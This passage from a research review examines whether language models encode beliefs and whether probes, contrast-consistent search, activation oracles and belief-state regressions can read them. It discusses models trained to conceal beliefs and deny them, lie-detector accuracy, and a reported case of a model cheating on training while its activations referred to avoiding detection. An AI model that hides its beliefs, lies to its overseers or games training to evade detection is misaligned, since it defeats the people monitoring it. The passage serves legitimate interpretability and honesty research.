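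The main theorem assumes that training rewards agreement with an evaluator and does not distinguish between agents that perform perfectly in training. As described, Scientist AI meets neither condition. No evaluator grades its answers, and its loss is supposed to be zero only for a Predictor that matches the posterior on every query, including queries about hidden causes. A Predictor that reported what an evaluator would say about a crack, instead of the probability of a crack, would have a positive loss whenever the two differed. Bengio and colleagues describe this as turning the problem of generalizing beyond the training data into an optimization problem.

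However, this reply assumes that developers have such an objective. Since they can't calculate the posterior for most queries, they would have to use a substitute, such as how well the Predictor fits the records and how consistent its answers are. The question is then whether an honest Predictor and an evaluation simulator could do equally well on that substitute.

The inspector in the earlier example is always right in training but finds only half of the cracks in a new make of pump. If the contextualization system records the inspector's findings as factual observations, the statements "the casing is cracked" and "the inspector would report a crack" fit those records equally well. The records therefore don't determine whether the Predictor will answer 0.64 or 0.32 when asked whether a new pump with two alarms is cracked.

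If the system instead records the findings as communication acts, the Predictor has separate variables for the crack and for the inspector's report. It can give a probability of 0.64 for the crack and 0.32 for the report, and an engineer can ask about both. This is an advantage over a model that learns only to match the inspector's verdicts. But the Predictor still has to attach the right meaning to each variable, and the dispute is about Assumption 4.11, that the Predictor will understand statements as people intend them. Other records may help, such as reports of pumps that leaked after the inspector passed them, because an evaluation simulator would fit the data less well if they were included. Without such records, the developers cannot rule out an evaluation simulator, and Friedl and colleagues' argument applies to Scientist AI much as it does to other systems.

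The two groups also define honesty differently. For Friedl and colleagues, an honest answer matches the system's own beliefs, while for Bengio and colleagues it matches the posterior that the data and prior support. Suppose the network's activations encode a mistaken 0.30 probability of a crack, but the Predictor has been trained to answer 0.64, the correct posterior. That answer is honest by Bengio and colleagues' definition but dishonest by Friedl and colleagues' if the 0.30 counts as the system's belief, even though the 0.64 is more useful to an engineer. Both definitions count the answer as dishonest in the more worrying case, where the network has correctly inferred a crack and the Predictor answers that there probably isn't one, though that answer looks the same as an honest mistake unless someone opens the pump.

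## The view that beliefs should be read from the network's activations

If a network has the information to answer 0.95 and the model answers 0.31, an engineer might do better to ignore the answer and measure the activations. Training on graded answers shapes what a model outputs, but the network may still need a good estimate of the hidden cause for its other tasks, just as the predictor in the vault example has to represent tampering.

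Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) make a general version of this argument in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Knowing what is true helps with many tasks, so training may build an internal representation of truth even while it teaches the model to repeat common misconceptions or to write falsehoods that human raters approve. The training objective causes these errors, so Burns and colleagues don't expect larger models alone to fix them. Researchers can also record every activation in a network, change one and run the same input again, which nobody can do with a human witness.

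A readout could be useful even if it were no more accurate than the model's answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) points out that the readout only needs to make different mistakes from the model's outputs and the human graders, because people can then examine the cases where the three disagree.

### Linear probes

The simplest readout is a linear probe. If φ(x) is the list of activations that a network computes from an input x, the probe's output is

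p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b).

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight in the list θ, then adds up the results and a constant b. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. In a supervised probe, researchers choose θ and b to fit examples with known answers, without changing the network. The weights define a direction in the space of activations along which the probe's output rises.

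Suppose the network that forecasts pump alarms has an activation equal to the number of alarms minus the number of silent days. Each alarm multiplies the odds of a crack by four, so it adds ln 4 ≈ 1.386 to the log odds, which start at ln(1/9) ≈ −2.197. A probe with weight 1.386 on that activation and constant −2.197 therefore gives exactly the posterior. After two alarms, the log odds are 0.575, so the probability of a crack is σ(0.575) = 0.64. Training the probe with the logarithmic score on enough opened pumps would yield this weight and constant.

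The probe still learns whatever its labels record, so a probe trained on an inspector's verdicts could end up predicting verdicts instead of cracks. Its simplicity offers some protection, because a weighted sum can't simulate the inspector unless the network already computes what the inspector would conclude. A network that only forecasts alarms doesn't need to compute that. The protection is weaker for a language model, because representing what people believe helps it predict human writing.

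### Contrast-consistent search

For most hidden causes nobody has the labels. Burns and colleagues tried to do without them by using the logic of truth: a statement and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no". It then fits a probe so that its outputs for the two, p⁺ and p⁻, give a low value of

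L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²,

averaged over all the questions. The first term penalizes pairs that don't sum to one. A probe that always output 0.5 would satisfy it perfectly, so the second term penalizes pairs in which neither number is close to zero.

The two statements also differ in that one ends in "yes" and the other in "no", and a probe could detect this difference instead of truth. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activations of all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement's activations, and did the same for the "no" statements. Reversing the probe leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't determine which end of the direction means "true". The researchers scored each probe both ways and kept the better result.

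Across ten datasets and five language models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias toward one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS remained accurate on that model, scoring 83.8% compared with 82.1% before.

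However, CCS is unsuited to uncertain causes. After two alarms, a probe that outputs 0.64 for "cracked" and 0.36 for "intact" has a loss of 0.13, while one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. The second term of the loss therefore pushes the outputs toward certainty, whatever the network's internal estimate is. Herrmann and Levinstein (2023), in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, make the same criticism and conclude that CCS could at best recover which claims a model treats as true or false, not the probabilities it assigns to them.

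### Failures under negation

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein tested both kinds of probe on LLaMA 30b. For the supervised kind, they followed Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who had trained small neural networks on about 6,000 labeled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. These probes did well on subjects left out of their training, but hardly any of the statements contained "not".

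*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) reports that five of six probes did worse than chance on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Adding 550 negated statements about companies to the probes' training data did not fix this. A probe that responded to whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together would behave much like this, since the negated sentence contains the same words.

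CCS did no better on simple sentences and their negations. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and 50% is the lowest possible score because accuracy is measured in whichever of the two directions gives the better result. Yet the loss was close to zero, so the probes had found something that satisfied the constraint. Some of the nonlinear probes had learned to detect which sentences contained a negation, even though the averages were subtracted.

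The philosophers think this problem has a cause beyond a poor choice of data. For any statement X and any property H, the probabilities of "X is true and has H" and "X is false or lacks H" sum to one, so a consistency check can't distinguish "true" from "true and commonly believed". For the new make of pump, "the inspector would report a crack" has probability 0.32 and its negation 0.68, which is as consistent as 0.64 and 0.36. Labels have a related weakness, because researchers can label only settled facts, which also tend to be widely believed and easy to check online. The data therefore fit several properties equally well.

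These results are from 2023, and later work has narrowed the negation problem. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that success depends more on the language model than on the probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) traces part of the failure to which layer is probed. Probes trained on simple factual statements separated true ones from false ones almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. In layers 4 to 10, they misclassified nearly all negated statements, but in the middle layers they classified them well. Herrmann and Levinstein had used only the last layer and two slightly earlier ones, which may also have been a poor choice.

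CCS has done worse. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), it got 67% on a set of mathematics problems, 63% on questions that invite common misconceptions and 53% on judgments of helpfulness, even with the best layer and direction chosen afterwards. A newer method that also uses no labels got 77%, 91% and 68% on the same tasks. But Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested existing and new methods on datasets designed to reproduce three realistic difficulties, and found none that was reliable on all of them (*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, 2026).

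### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

A fairer test of reading beliefs needs a model that has the right answer but outputs a wrong one. Mallen and colleagues built 96 such "quirky" models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, the model should call a sum true for Bob only if its first digit is one too high, so it should call "22 + 59 = 91" true for Bob and false for Alice.

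Bob is like the evaluator in Friedl and colleagues' theorem who makes learnable mistakes, and the quirky model has learned to agree with Bob. The researchers trained probes only on Alice's questions, where the model's output matches the correct answer, so the probe could have learned either one. Testing it on Bob's questions shows which one it learned.

Most probes followed the truth. Mallen and colleagues measured them by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one (random guessing gives 0.5). On Bob's questions, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between a probe that had learned Bob's answers and one that had learned Alice's. In a harder test, they trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest. The reference probes for Bob's and Alice's answers scored 0.53 and 0.87, and the best method scored 0.79,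 recovering about three quarters of the gap.

The choice of layer also mattered. Middle layers tended to carry the correct answer whichever name was in the prompt, while probes on later layers sometimes reproduced the model's output. In practice, nobody would have labels for the untrusted questions, so the researchers chose the earliest layer whose probe performed nearly as well as the best one on the trusted questions.

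CCS rarely copied the model's output. It needs no labels, so it is meant to work when trained on all the questions, but it then recovered only 15% of the gap, compared with 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions. Varying the wording also reduced recovery. For one model, Mistral 7B, mixing ten or more question formats lowered the average over all methods from 63% to 41%, though ending every question in a standard way brought it back to 61%.

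The set-up makes the truth easier to find than it might be elsewhere. The network is fine-tuned to answer correctly when a question names Alice and to make Bob's mistakes when it names Bob, which encourages it to keep the correct answer available. If a model's graders all made the same mistake, its training would include no equivalent of Alice's correct answers. Bob's mistakes also follow one simple rule per task, and the models are small by current standards, with at most 12 billion parameters. AUROC measures only the order of the scores, so a probe could rank every pump correctly by its chance of a crack and still output 0.9 when it should output 0.64.

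### Models trained to conceal a belief

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes a harder test, run at the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers trained 13 models with hidden behaviors that the models deny when asked. In one family, the model acts on a belief that the user is female. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but when asked, it claims to have no information about the user's gender. The researchers compared these models with ordinary ones that they had instructed to lie about trivia.

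The table shows the median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged as lies and the share of honest answers identified as honest, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
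| Probe on the activations at the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using the model's replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's AUROC fell much less than its balanced accuracy. The probe still ranked many lies above honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary text no longer separated the two. Cooney and colleagues also found a threshold problem when they repeated an earlier study that had reported catching at least 96% of instructed lies with 1% false alarms. The code that set the threshold contained an error, and the corrected figure was 73.2%.

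Testing a lie detector also requires knowing what the model believes, which is what the detector is supposed to reveal. A model trained to call the sky green might believe it, or might only have learned to produce the words. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven existing families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. For their own models, they kept only training examples whose written reasoning expressed the belief, then checked that the belief affected behavior on new tasks. The better of the two base models acted on its trained belief about gender in 78% of new situations. This method favors beliefs that appear in writing. As expected, a fourth detector, a language model that reads the reasoning, did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

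They conclude that such detectors may help an audit as one tool among several, but can't support a claim such as "this model does not believe X, with 95% probability". Lies might be harder to detect in a model trained against the probe than in the models they tested. But when models were instructed to lie, detectors worked better on the more capable ones, so truth may become easier to read as models improve, though nobody has yet shown the same trend for models trained to lie.

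### Decoders that answer in words

A probe answers one fixed question. In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed LatentQA, in which a second language model, the decoder, takes activations and any question about them as input and answers in words. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they trained the decoder on activations paired with questions and answers. For example, they might instruct a model to talk like a pirate, record its activations and train the decoder to answer a question about the model's tone. Another language model wrote the instructions, questions and answers.

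Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, and a task in which the decoder predicts the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. To insert an activation vector v into the decoder, they add it to the decoder's own activation h at a placeholder word, after rescaling it to the same length:

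h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The rescaling makes vectors from different sources comparable, but it discards their length. If a network encoded the strength of its evidence partly in the length of v, the oracle would not receive that part.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with secrets, including some that had learned to give hints about a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, they fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people and gave them only the sentence "My name is" followed by a name. When asked for details such as the person's favorite food, oracles for the openly available models were right about 14% of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The fine-tuned models themselves answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly,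 so asking a model can work much better than reading its activations when it isn't concealing the answer.

The oracles also give definite answers when they have little evidence, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. The researchers list this lack of calibration as a main limitation. An engineer who asked an oracle about a crack might get "yes" whether the network's probability of a crack was 0.51 or 0.99.

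### Separating readings from guesses

A decoder is a capable language model, so it can get an answer right without reading the belief in question. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes two ways this happens. The oracle may reconstruct the text the model was processing and answer from that, which is called text inversion, or it may answer from its own general knowledge. The publicly released oracles tested in the paper often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made things up when pressed for detail.

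Suppose an oracle reconstructs "the alarm sounded on Monday and Tuesday" from the controller's activations and works out a probability of 0.64. The answer is correct, but the oracle inferred it from the text, and the controller's own probability might differ. To check, an experimenter could train one controller on a set of pumps where 10% are cracked and another on a set where 50% are, then give both the same two alarms. The controllers' posteriors should be 0.64 and 0.94, but an oracle that only reconstructs the text will give the same answer for both. The test with fictional people uses the same idea, since a name alone doesn't reveal a favorite food. When Li and colleagues first ran a version of that test in 2025, LatentQA decoders did not do significantly better than chance.

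*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tries to improve the oracles with better training conversations and with activations from several layers and positions at once, but still names text inversion as an obstacle to evaluating them. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) has one model turn an activation into text without seeing the question, so that the question can't prompt it to invent something relevant. A second model then answers from that text alone. But training begins with reconstructing the original input, so in the pump example the first model might well return the alarm record and leave the inference to the second.

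*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduces natural language autoencoders, which check a description of an activation against the activation itself. One model describes the activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards both models for a close match, so the description has to carry information about the activation, not just sound plausible. Anthropic reports that after its model Claude Mythos Preview had cheated on a training task, the descriptions of its activations referred to avoiding detection.

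A description could help to rebuild most of an activation and still misstate a small part of it, such as the probability of a crack. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, notes that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer. It also describes experiments in which researchers edited a description and the model's output changed. These experiments are stronger evidence because they show that the described content affects what the model does, at least in the cases tried.

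### Four standards for a belief

In their 2024 paper, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state a belief. Each is a matter of degree, and they leave open whether any state in a language model meets them well enough:

- **Accuracy:** what researchers decode from the state is mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer, or scores well under a proper scoring rule if the state represents probabilities.
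- **Coherence:** the decoded beliefs are logically consistent or obey the laws of probability, and rephrasing a statement doesn't change them.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

If nobody has opened a pump, researchers can't check whether a probe of the model's activations is right about cracks inside it. They would have to test the probe on other statements, such as reports of leaks that somebody later confirmed. They could also include statements that no model could reasonably be confident about either way. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even." A good probe should output about 0.5 for this statement, but the CCS loss would push the output toward 0 or 1.

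Testing a probe for coherence requires no labels. If the probe outputs 0.64 for "the casing is cracked", it should output 0.36 for "the casing is intact" and 0.64 for "there is a crack in the casing". Passing this test would rule out probes that respond to wording, but not a probe for what the inspector would report, or one for a model that has the cracked and intact pumps reversed.

If a network represented truth the same way across all subjects, a probe that works on other subjects could be trusted on unobserved causes such as cracks. But researchers can check this only on subjects for which they have labels, and even there the evidence is mixed, since the direction in the activations that represents truth can differ between plain statements and their negations. Applying the probe to causes that nobody has observed requires the same extrapolation as applying calibration training to them.

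Under the standard of use, researchers can test a probe without opened pumps or similar subjects. After two alarms, the network forecasts a third with probability 0.584. If researchers move the activations along the probe's direction until it reports a crack with certainty, the forecast should rise to 0.8. If they move them the other way until it reports an intact casing, the forecast should fall to 0.2. If the forecast doesn't change, the probe has found something the network doesn't use to forecast alarms. The same experiment might show that a probe tracks the inspector's opinion instead of the crack, because changing that opinion should alter the network's predictions of the inspector's reports but not its predictions of alarms.

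Even a successful intervention would not show that the variable represents cracks, because it would work equally well if the variable tracked loose brackets that set off the alarm, or any other property of the pumps whose alarms go off often. It also would not show that the network's estimate is correct. To check that, researchers need to calculate the posterior themselves and compare it with the activations, which they can do when they have designed the process that generates the data.

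## Do trained networks carry probabilities over hidden causes?

Researchers who want to compare a network's activations with the correct posterior usually generate the training data from a hidden Markov model. In this model, a hidden state changes randomly at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each step produces a visible symbol, or token. The network receives only the tokens, but the experimenter knows all the probabilities and can calculate the exact posterior after any sequence.

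### Why good predictions can require a belief state

The pump example becomes a hidden Markov model if the casing can crack while the engineer is watching. Suppose an intact casing cracks each night with probability 0.05 and a cracked one stays cracked. The alarm probabilities are still 0.8 and 0.2, and one pump in ten starts with a crack.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write a belief state as a row of numbers η, one for each hidden state, and update it after a token x by

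η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**).

The entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i produces x and moves to state j. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numbers in the numerator, which is the probability of x. For an alarm, the matrix is:

| | Intact tomorrow | Cracked tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Intact today | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 |
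| Cracked today | 0 | 0.8 |

The belief starts at 0.9 for intact and 0.1 for cracked. After an alarm, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.171 for intact and 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.089 for cracked. Dividing each by their sum, 0.26, gives a new belief of 0.66 and 0.34. The probability of a crack is higher than the earlier 0.31 because the casing has had another night to crack. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) separates the belief before that extra night from the belief after it, and compares activations with the belief after it, because the next forecast depends on the state that will produce the next token.

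If the casing never changed, a network could forecast alarms from the number of alarms minus the number of silent days. Now that the casing can change, the order matters too. The probability of a crack the next morning is 0.16 after an alarm followed by a silent day, but 0.28 after a silent day followed by an alarm, because the latest reading is better evidence of the casing's present condition. The belief state accounts for this order and still contains everything in the history that helps to predict future readings. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses this property to define a belief state as any summary of the past that predicts the whole future as well as the full past does.

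Predicting only the next token can require less information than predicting the whole future. Shai and colleagues give the example of a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who has seen nothing gives the next digit a 50% chance of being 0, and so does an observer who has just seen "01" and knows that the random digit comes next. But only the second observer knows that the digit after the random one will be 0.

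A network that discarded this difference would make worse forecasts later. A recurrent network carries only a summary of the past from one step to the next, so an optimal one must keep the difference in that summary. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens, so it could recompute the difference when needed. Shai and colleagues therefore tested whether transformers keep it.

### A fractal in the activations

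Researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next token of a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, each matched to one of the tokens A, B and C. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability 0.05 and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits the token that matches its current state with probability 0.85. After a single A, the ideal belief is 0.85 for A's state and 0.075 for each of the others. If a B follows, the probabilities become 0.36 for A's state, 0.59 for B's and 0.05 for C's.

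Three probabilities that add up to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Updating on a letter maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, pulled toward that letter's corner. Repeating this for many letters produces copies within copies, so the ideal beliefs form a fractal.

The layers of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to. In this network the list had 64 numbers. Shai and colleagues recorded it for every possible input, calculated the ideal belief b for each one and fitted a linear regression from the activations a:

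b ≈ Wa + c.

The regression's output, plotted in the triangle, formed the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The fractal had emerged gradually during training, and a regression fitted to 20% of the data reproduced it on the other 80%. A regression fitted after shuffling the ideal beliefs among the inputs put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce fractals from arbitrary activations.

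However, Mess3 can't show that the network represents hidden states in addition to its forecasts. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that a linear formula converts beliefs about Mess3's hidden states into next-token probabilities and back. The pump has the same problem, because the probability of an alarm is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the probability of a crack. A linear probe that can decode either probability can also decode the other.

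A second process used by Shai and colleagues avoids this. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer moves among 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. The regression recovered all 36, but only from the activations of all layers together. The researchers then measured the distances between belief states in the network's representation. Distances between the ideal beliefs explained 95% of the variation in these distances, while distances between next-bit forecasts explained only 31%. The network therefore distinguished between beliefs even when they gave the same forecast for the next bit.

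The network did not have to represent its beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. They also acknowledge that their processes have only three to five hidden states. Natural language would have more states than the residual stream has dimensions, so a network could represent its beliefs only in compressed form.

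### Beliefs formed from a prompt

A language model can also receive data from a new process in its prompt, after training has fixed its weights. It then has to learn how the process works while inferring its current state. Balcells and colleagues gave six openly available models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

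Linear probes then recovered the ideal beliefs with a best R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.83 to 0.99 across models and processes, compared with extremely low values for shuffled beliefs. For two of the three families of processes designed for the study, the activations also revealed more about the belief than the exact next-token probabilities would.

These scores overstate how much of the history the models track. On sequences in which each letter depended at most on the previous one, probes for the full process's beliefs still did surprisingly well. Much of a high R² can therefore come from the last few letters. In most cases, probes did better on sequences from the full process, and the advantage tended to be larger where theory predicted it would be.

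The models' forecasts were less impressive than the probe results. One of the larger models, Qwen3.5-9B, typically forecast about as well as a predictor that uses only the last four letters or so. For most combinations of model and process, a readout fitted to intermediate layers forecast better than the model's own output. This resembles the pump controller whose activations contain better evidence of a crack than its answer does, though here the gap may have nothing to do with concealment.

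A short memory can be enough for good forecasts, since old tokens become less informative when the hidden state keeps changing. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a one-layer transformer on a single three-state process. Its attention concentrated on a few recent tokens, and its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight. They also compared 12 language models with standard prediction algorithms on 75 processes, and no single algorithm matched the models' behavior throughout. So even when a belief can be decoded from a network, the network may not compute it by applying the update formula one token at a time.

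Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied hidden quantities that vary continuously. They gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, whose mean and standard deviation the model had to infer. After about 100 numbers, its forecasts closely matched the distribution. The model's activations moved along one smooth curve as the mean varied and along another as the standard deviation varied.

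The researchers also switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The mean of the model's forecasts soon followed, but their spread grew much larger and took about another 300 tokens to return to the correct level. The extra spread may reflect uncertainty about what had changed, although a model that simply pooled old and new numbers would also make wider forecasts for a while.

It is less clear that the curves represent posteriors. After seeing 1,000 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, an ideal observer knows the mean to within about 3. The ideal forecast is then almost the same as one based on a single best estimate of the mean, so the activations could encode that estimate without encoding any uncertainty about it.

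### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over the hidden causes of ordinary English. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a hidden variable to text written by a language model, Gemma-2-2B. He took eight directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into thousands of directions, many of which correspond to recognizable features of text. The directions he chose were unrelated to each other and hard to notice in the output.

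As the teacher model wrote each token, he added one of the eight directions to its activations. The direction followed a hidden Markov model whose states were arranged in a ring. With probability 0.95 it stayed the same for the next token, and otherwise it changed to one of the two neighboring directions. The resulting 400,000 documents look like ordinary but somewhat incoherent text. He then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on this text alone.

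The correct posterior comes from an ideal observer who knows the ring's probabilities and can calculate how likely the teacher is to write each token under each of the eight directions. If bₜ(j) is the probability that direction j was active for token t, the observer's update is

bₜ(j) ∝ Σᵢ bₜ₋₁(i) × P(i → j) × P(token t | j, earlier text).

The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be divided by their sum. The formula is exact only if earlier directions affect the teacher solely through the text. Jerpelea ensured this by recomputing the teacher's memory of the text, without the added directions, before every token.

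The table compares his student with two controls, all tested on documents from the ring. R² measures the fit to the observer's posterior, and accuracy is the share of tokens where the probe's most probable direction was the active one. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 12.5%.

| Predictor | R² | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 1 | 76.2% |
| Student trained on the ring | 0.49 | 57.7% |
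| Control trained on the same directions with jumps to any other state | 0.41 | 52% |
| Control trained on ordinary teacher text | low | above chance |

The student learned much about a variable that no one had labeled, but a model could achieve most of its fit without learning the ring. The control with random jumps, which had learned to recognize the eight directions, came within 0.08 of the student's fit. Jerpelea attributes this difference to the student having learned which states can follow which. When he looked only at the text before the first switch, where that information is useless, the difference disappeared.

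The experiment also connects beliefs with the features that interpretability researchers look for. Jerpelea averaged the student's activations for each of the eight states, again using only text before the first switch, and tested whether the averages lay on a circle. The true order of the ring fitted best of all 2,520 possible orders, and the circle explained 38% of the variation between the averages. In both controls, the true order did not stand out. He had chosen unrelated directions, so their arrangement in the student must come from how they followed one another in the text. Features with related meanings might acquire their arrangement in a similar way.

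Jerpelea notes that this evidence is correlational, comes from one teacher and one ring, and concerns structure that he put into the text himself. In the other experiments, the experimenters also chose the process, often because it had an interesting pattern of beliefs or because models could already predict it well. This allows an exact comparison with the posterior, but it doesn't show how often networks track the causes that occur in natural data.

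Training can affect how easily a probe finds a hidden variable. In a toy experiment from 2026, small transformers moved around a grid. They were not given their position and had to infer it from their moves and the nearby walls. A linear probe decoded the exact position about 71% of the time after ordinary training and 95% after training that also required the model to predict further ahead. Several ways of predicting ahead worked equally well. A more powerful, nonlinear probe could not recover the missing information from the ordinarily trained model, so the extra training did more than rearrange information that was already there. The experimenter cautions that the method needs labels for the hidden variable and provides no training incentive for a model to reveal deception or hidden goals.

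### Editing the belief

A good linear fit doesn't show that the network uses the belief, so several groups have edited the activations to see whether the forecast changes as Bayes' rule requires.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran this test on Shai and colleagues' own Mess3 network with two probes. One was an ordinary least-squares regression, like the original, and the other was a ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. They chose the penalty size that gave the best results when they edited the activations.

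| Probe | Error in decoding the belief | Error in the forecast after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |

The more accurate probe was useless for changing the forecast. To explain why, Emneby and colleagues split the activations into uncorrelated directions. The weight that a regression gives each direction is

w = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n),

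where λ is the penalty and n the number of examples. Suppose that one direction has variance 1 and covariance 0.5, while another barely varies, with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the direction that barely varies. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights are 0.45 and 0.01. In the Mess3 network, 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight lay on a single direction with almost no variance, and changing the activations along it had almost no effect. Testing the probe on new data did not reveal the problem.

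The ridge probe's success shows that a linear part of the activations controls the forecast in the right way. The edits were made just before the network's output, and in Mess3 each belief corresponds to exactly one forecast. A network that represented only its next-token forecast at that point should therefore give the same result.

A better test checks several predictions at once. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 tiny transformers on groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol stands for a cause, which is equally likely to be plus or minus. The other two stand for its effects, and each matches the cause with probability p. When an effect comes first, the network has to infer the cause to predict both remaining symbols.

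The researchers varied the internal estimate of the cause and compared the two predictions. With p = 0.9, a network that gives the cause a 0.95 probability of being plus should give the other effect a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. The predictions followed this relationship closely, most closely where p was highest. This is good evidence that a single internal quantity functions as a belief about the cause.

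However, the networks did not store the posterior as one number. The edited part of the activations takes only three values, for evidence in favor of plus, evidence in favor of minus, and evidence that cancels out. A later step makes the prediction more confident when two effects agree, so a probe on the edited part alone would miss how strong the evidence was. The cause was visible in many of the training sequences, so the result doesn't extend directly to causes that never appear in the data.

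Edits also work in larger models. Balcells and colleagues replaced the activations at the last ten letters of a sequence with those for a different belief. The forecasts moved to what the new belief implied, sometimes as accurately as the unedited model had forecast the original sequence. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. The researchers caution that the whole change might come from the part of the belief that determines the next letter. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports that, in transformers trained on interacting agents, mixing the original belief with a new one produced forecasts in between, which suggests that the network had learned a general relationship between belief and forecast.

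Tsvilodub and colleagues ran a similar test on the models that recommend flights. Inserting a different belief about the user's preferences changed the recommendations, while a random change to the activations had little effect. But this worked only when the inserted belief was very strong, and it did not work in the upper layers, even though a probe could still decode the model's belief there.

None of these edits tests whether a model can report the belief. Shai and colleagues' networks can output only A, B and C, or 0 and 1. A large language model has the vocabulary to report a belief, but an edit that changes its forecast of the next letter shows only that the belief affects that forecast.

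### Departures from Bayes' rule in large models

Large models update less reliably when researchers give them evidence in words and ask for probabilities. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in the prompt, across a range of tests.

Some errors depend on the order of the evidence. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models judged a criminal case as evidence came in. Their probabilities were often close to the Bayesian ones but dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Telling the models to follow Bayes' rule did not remove the effect.

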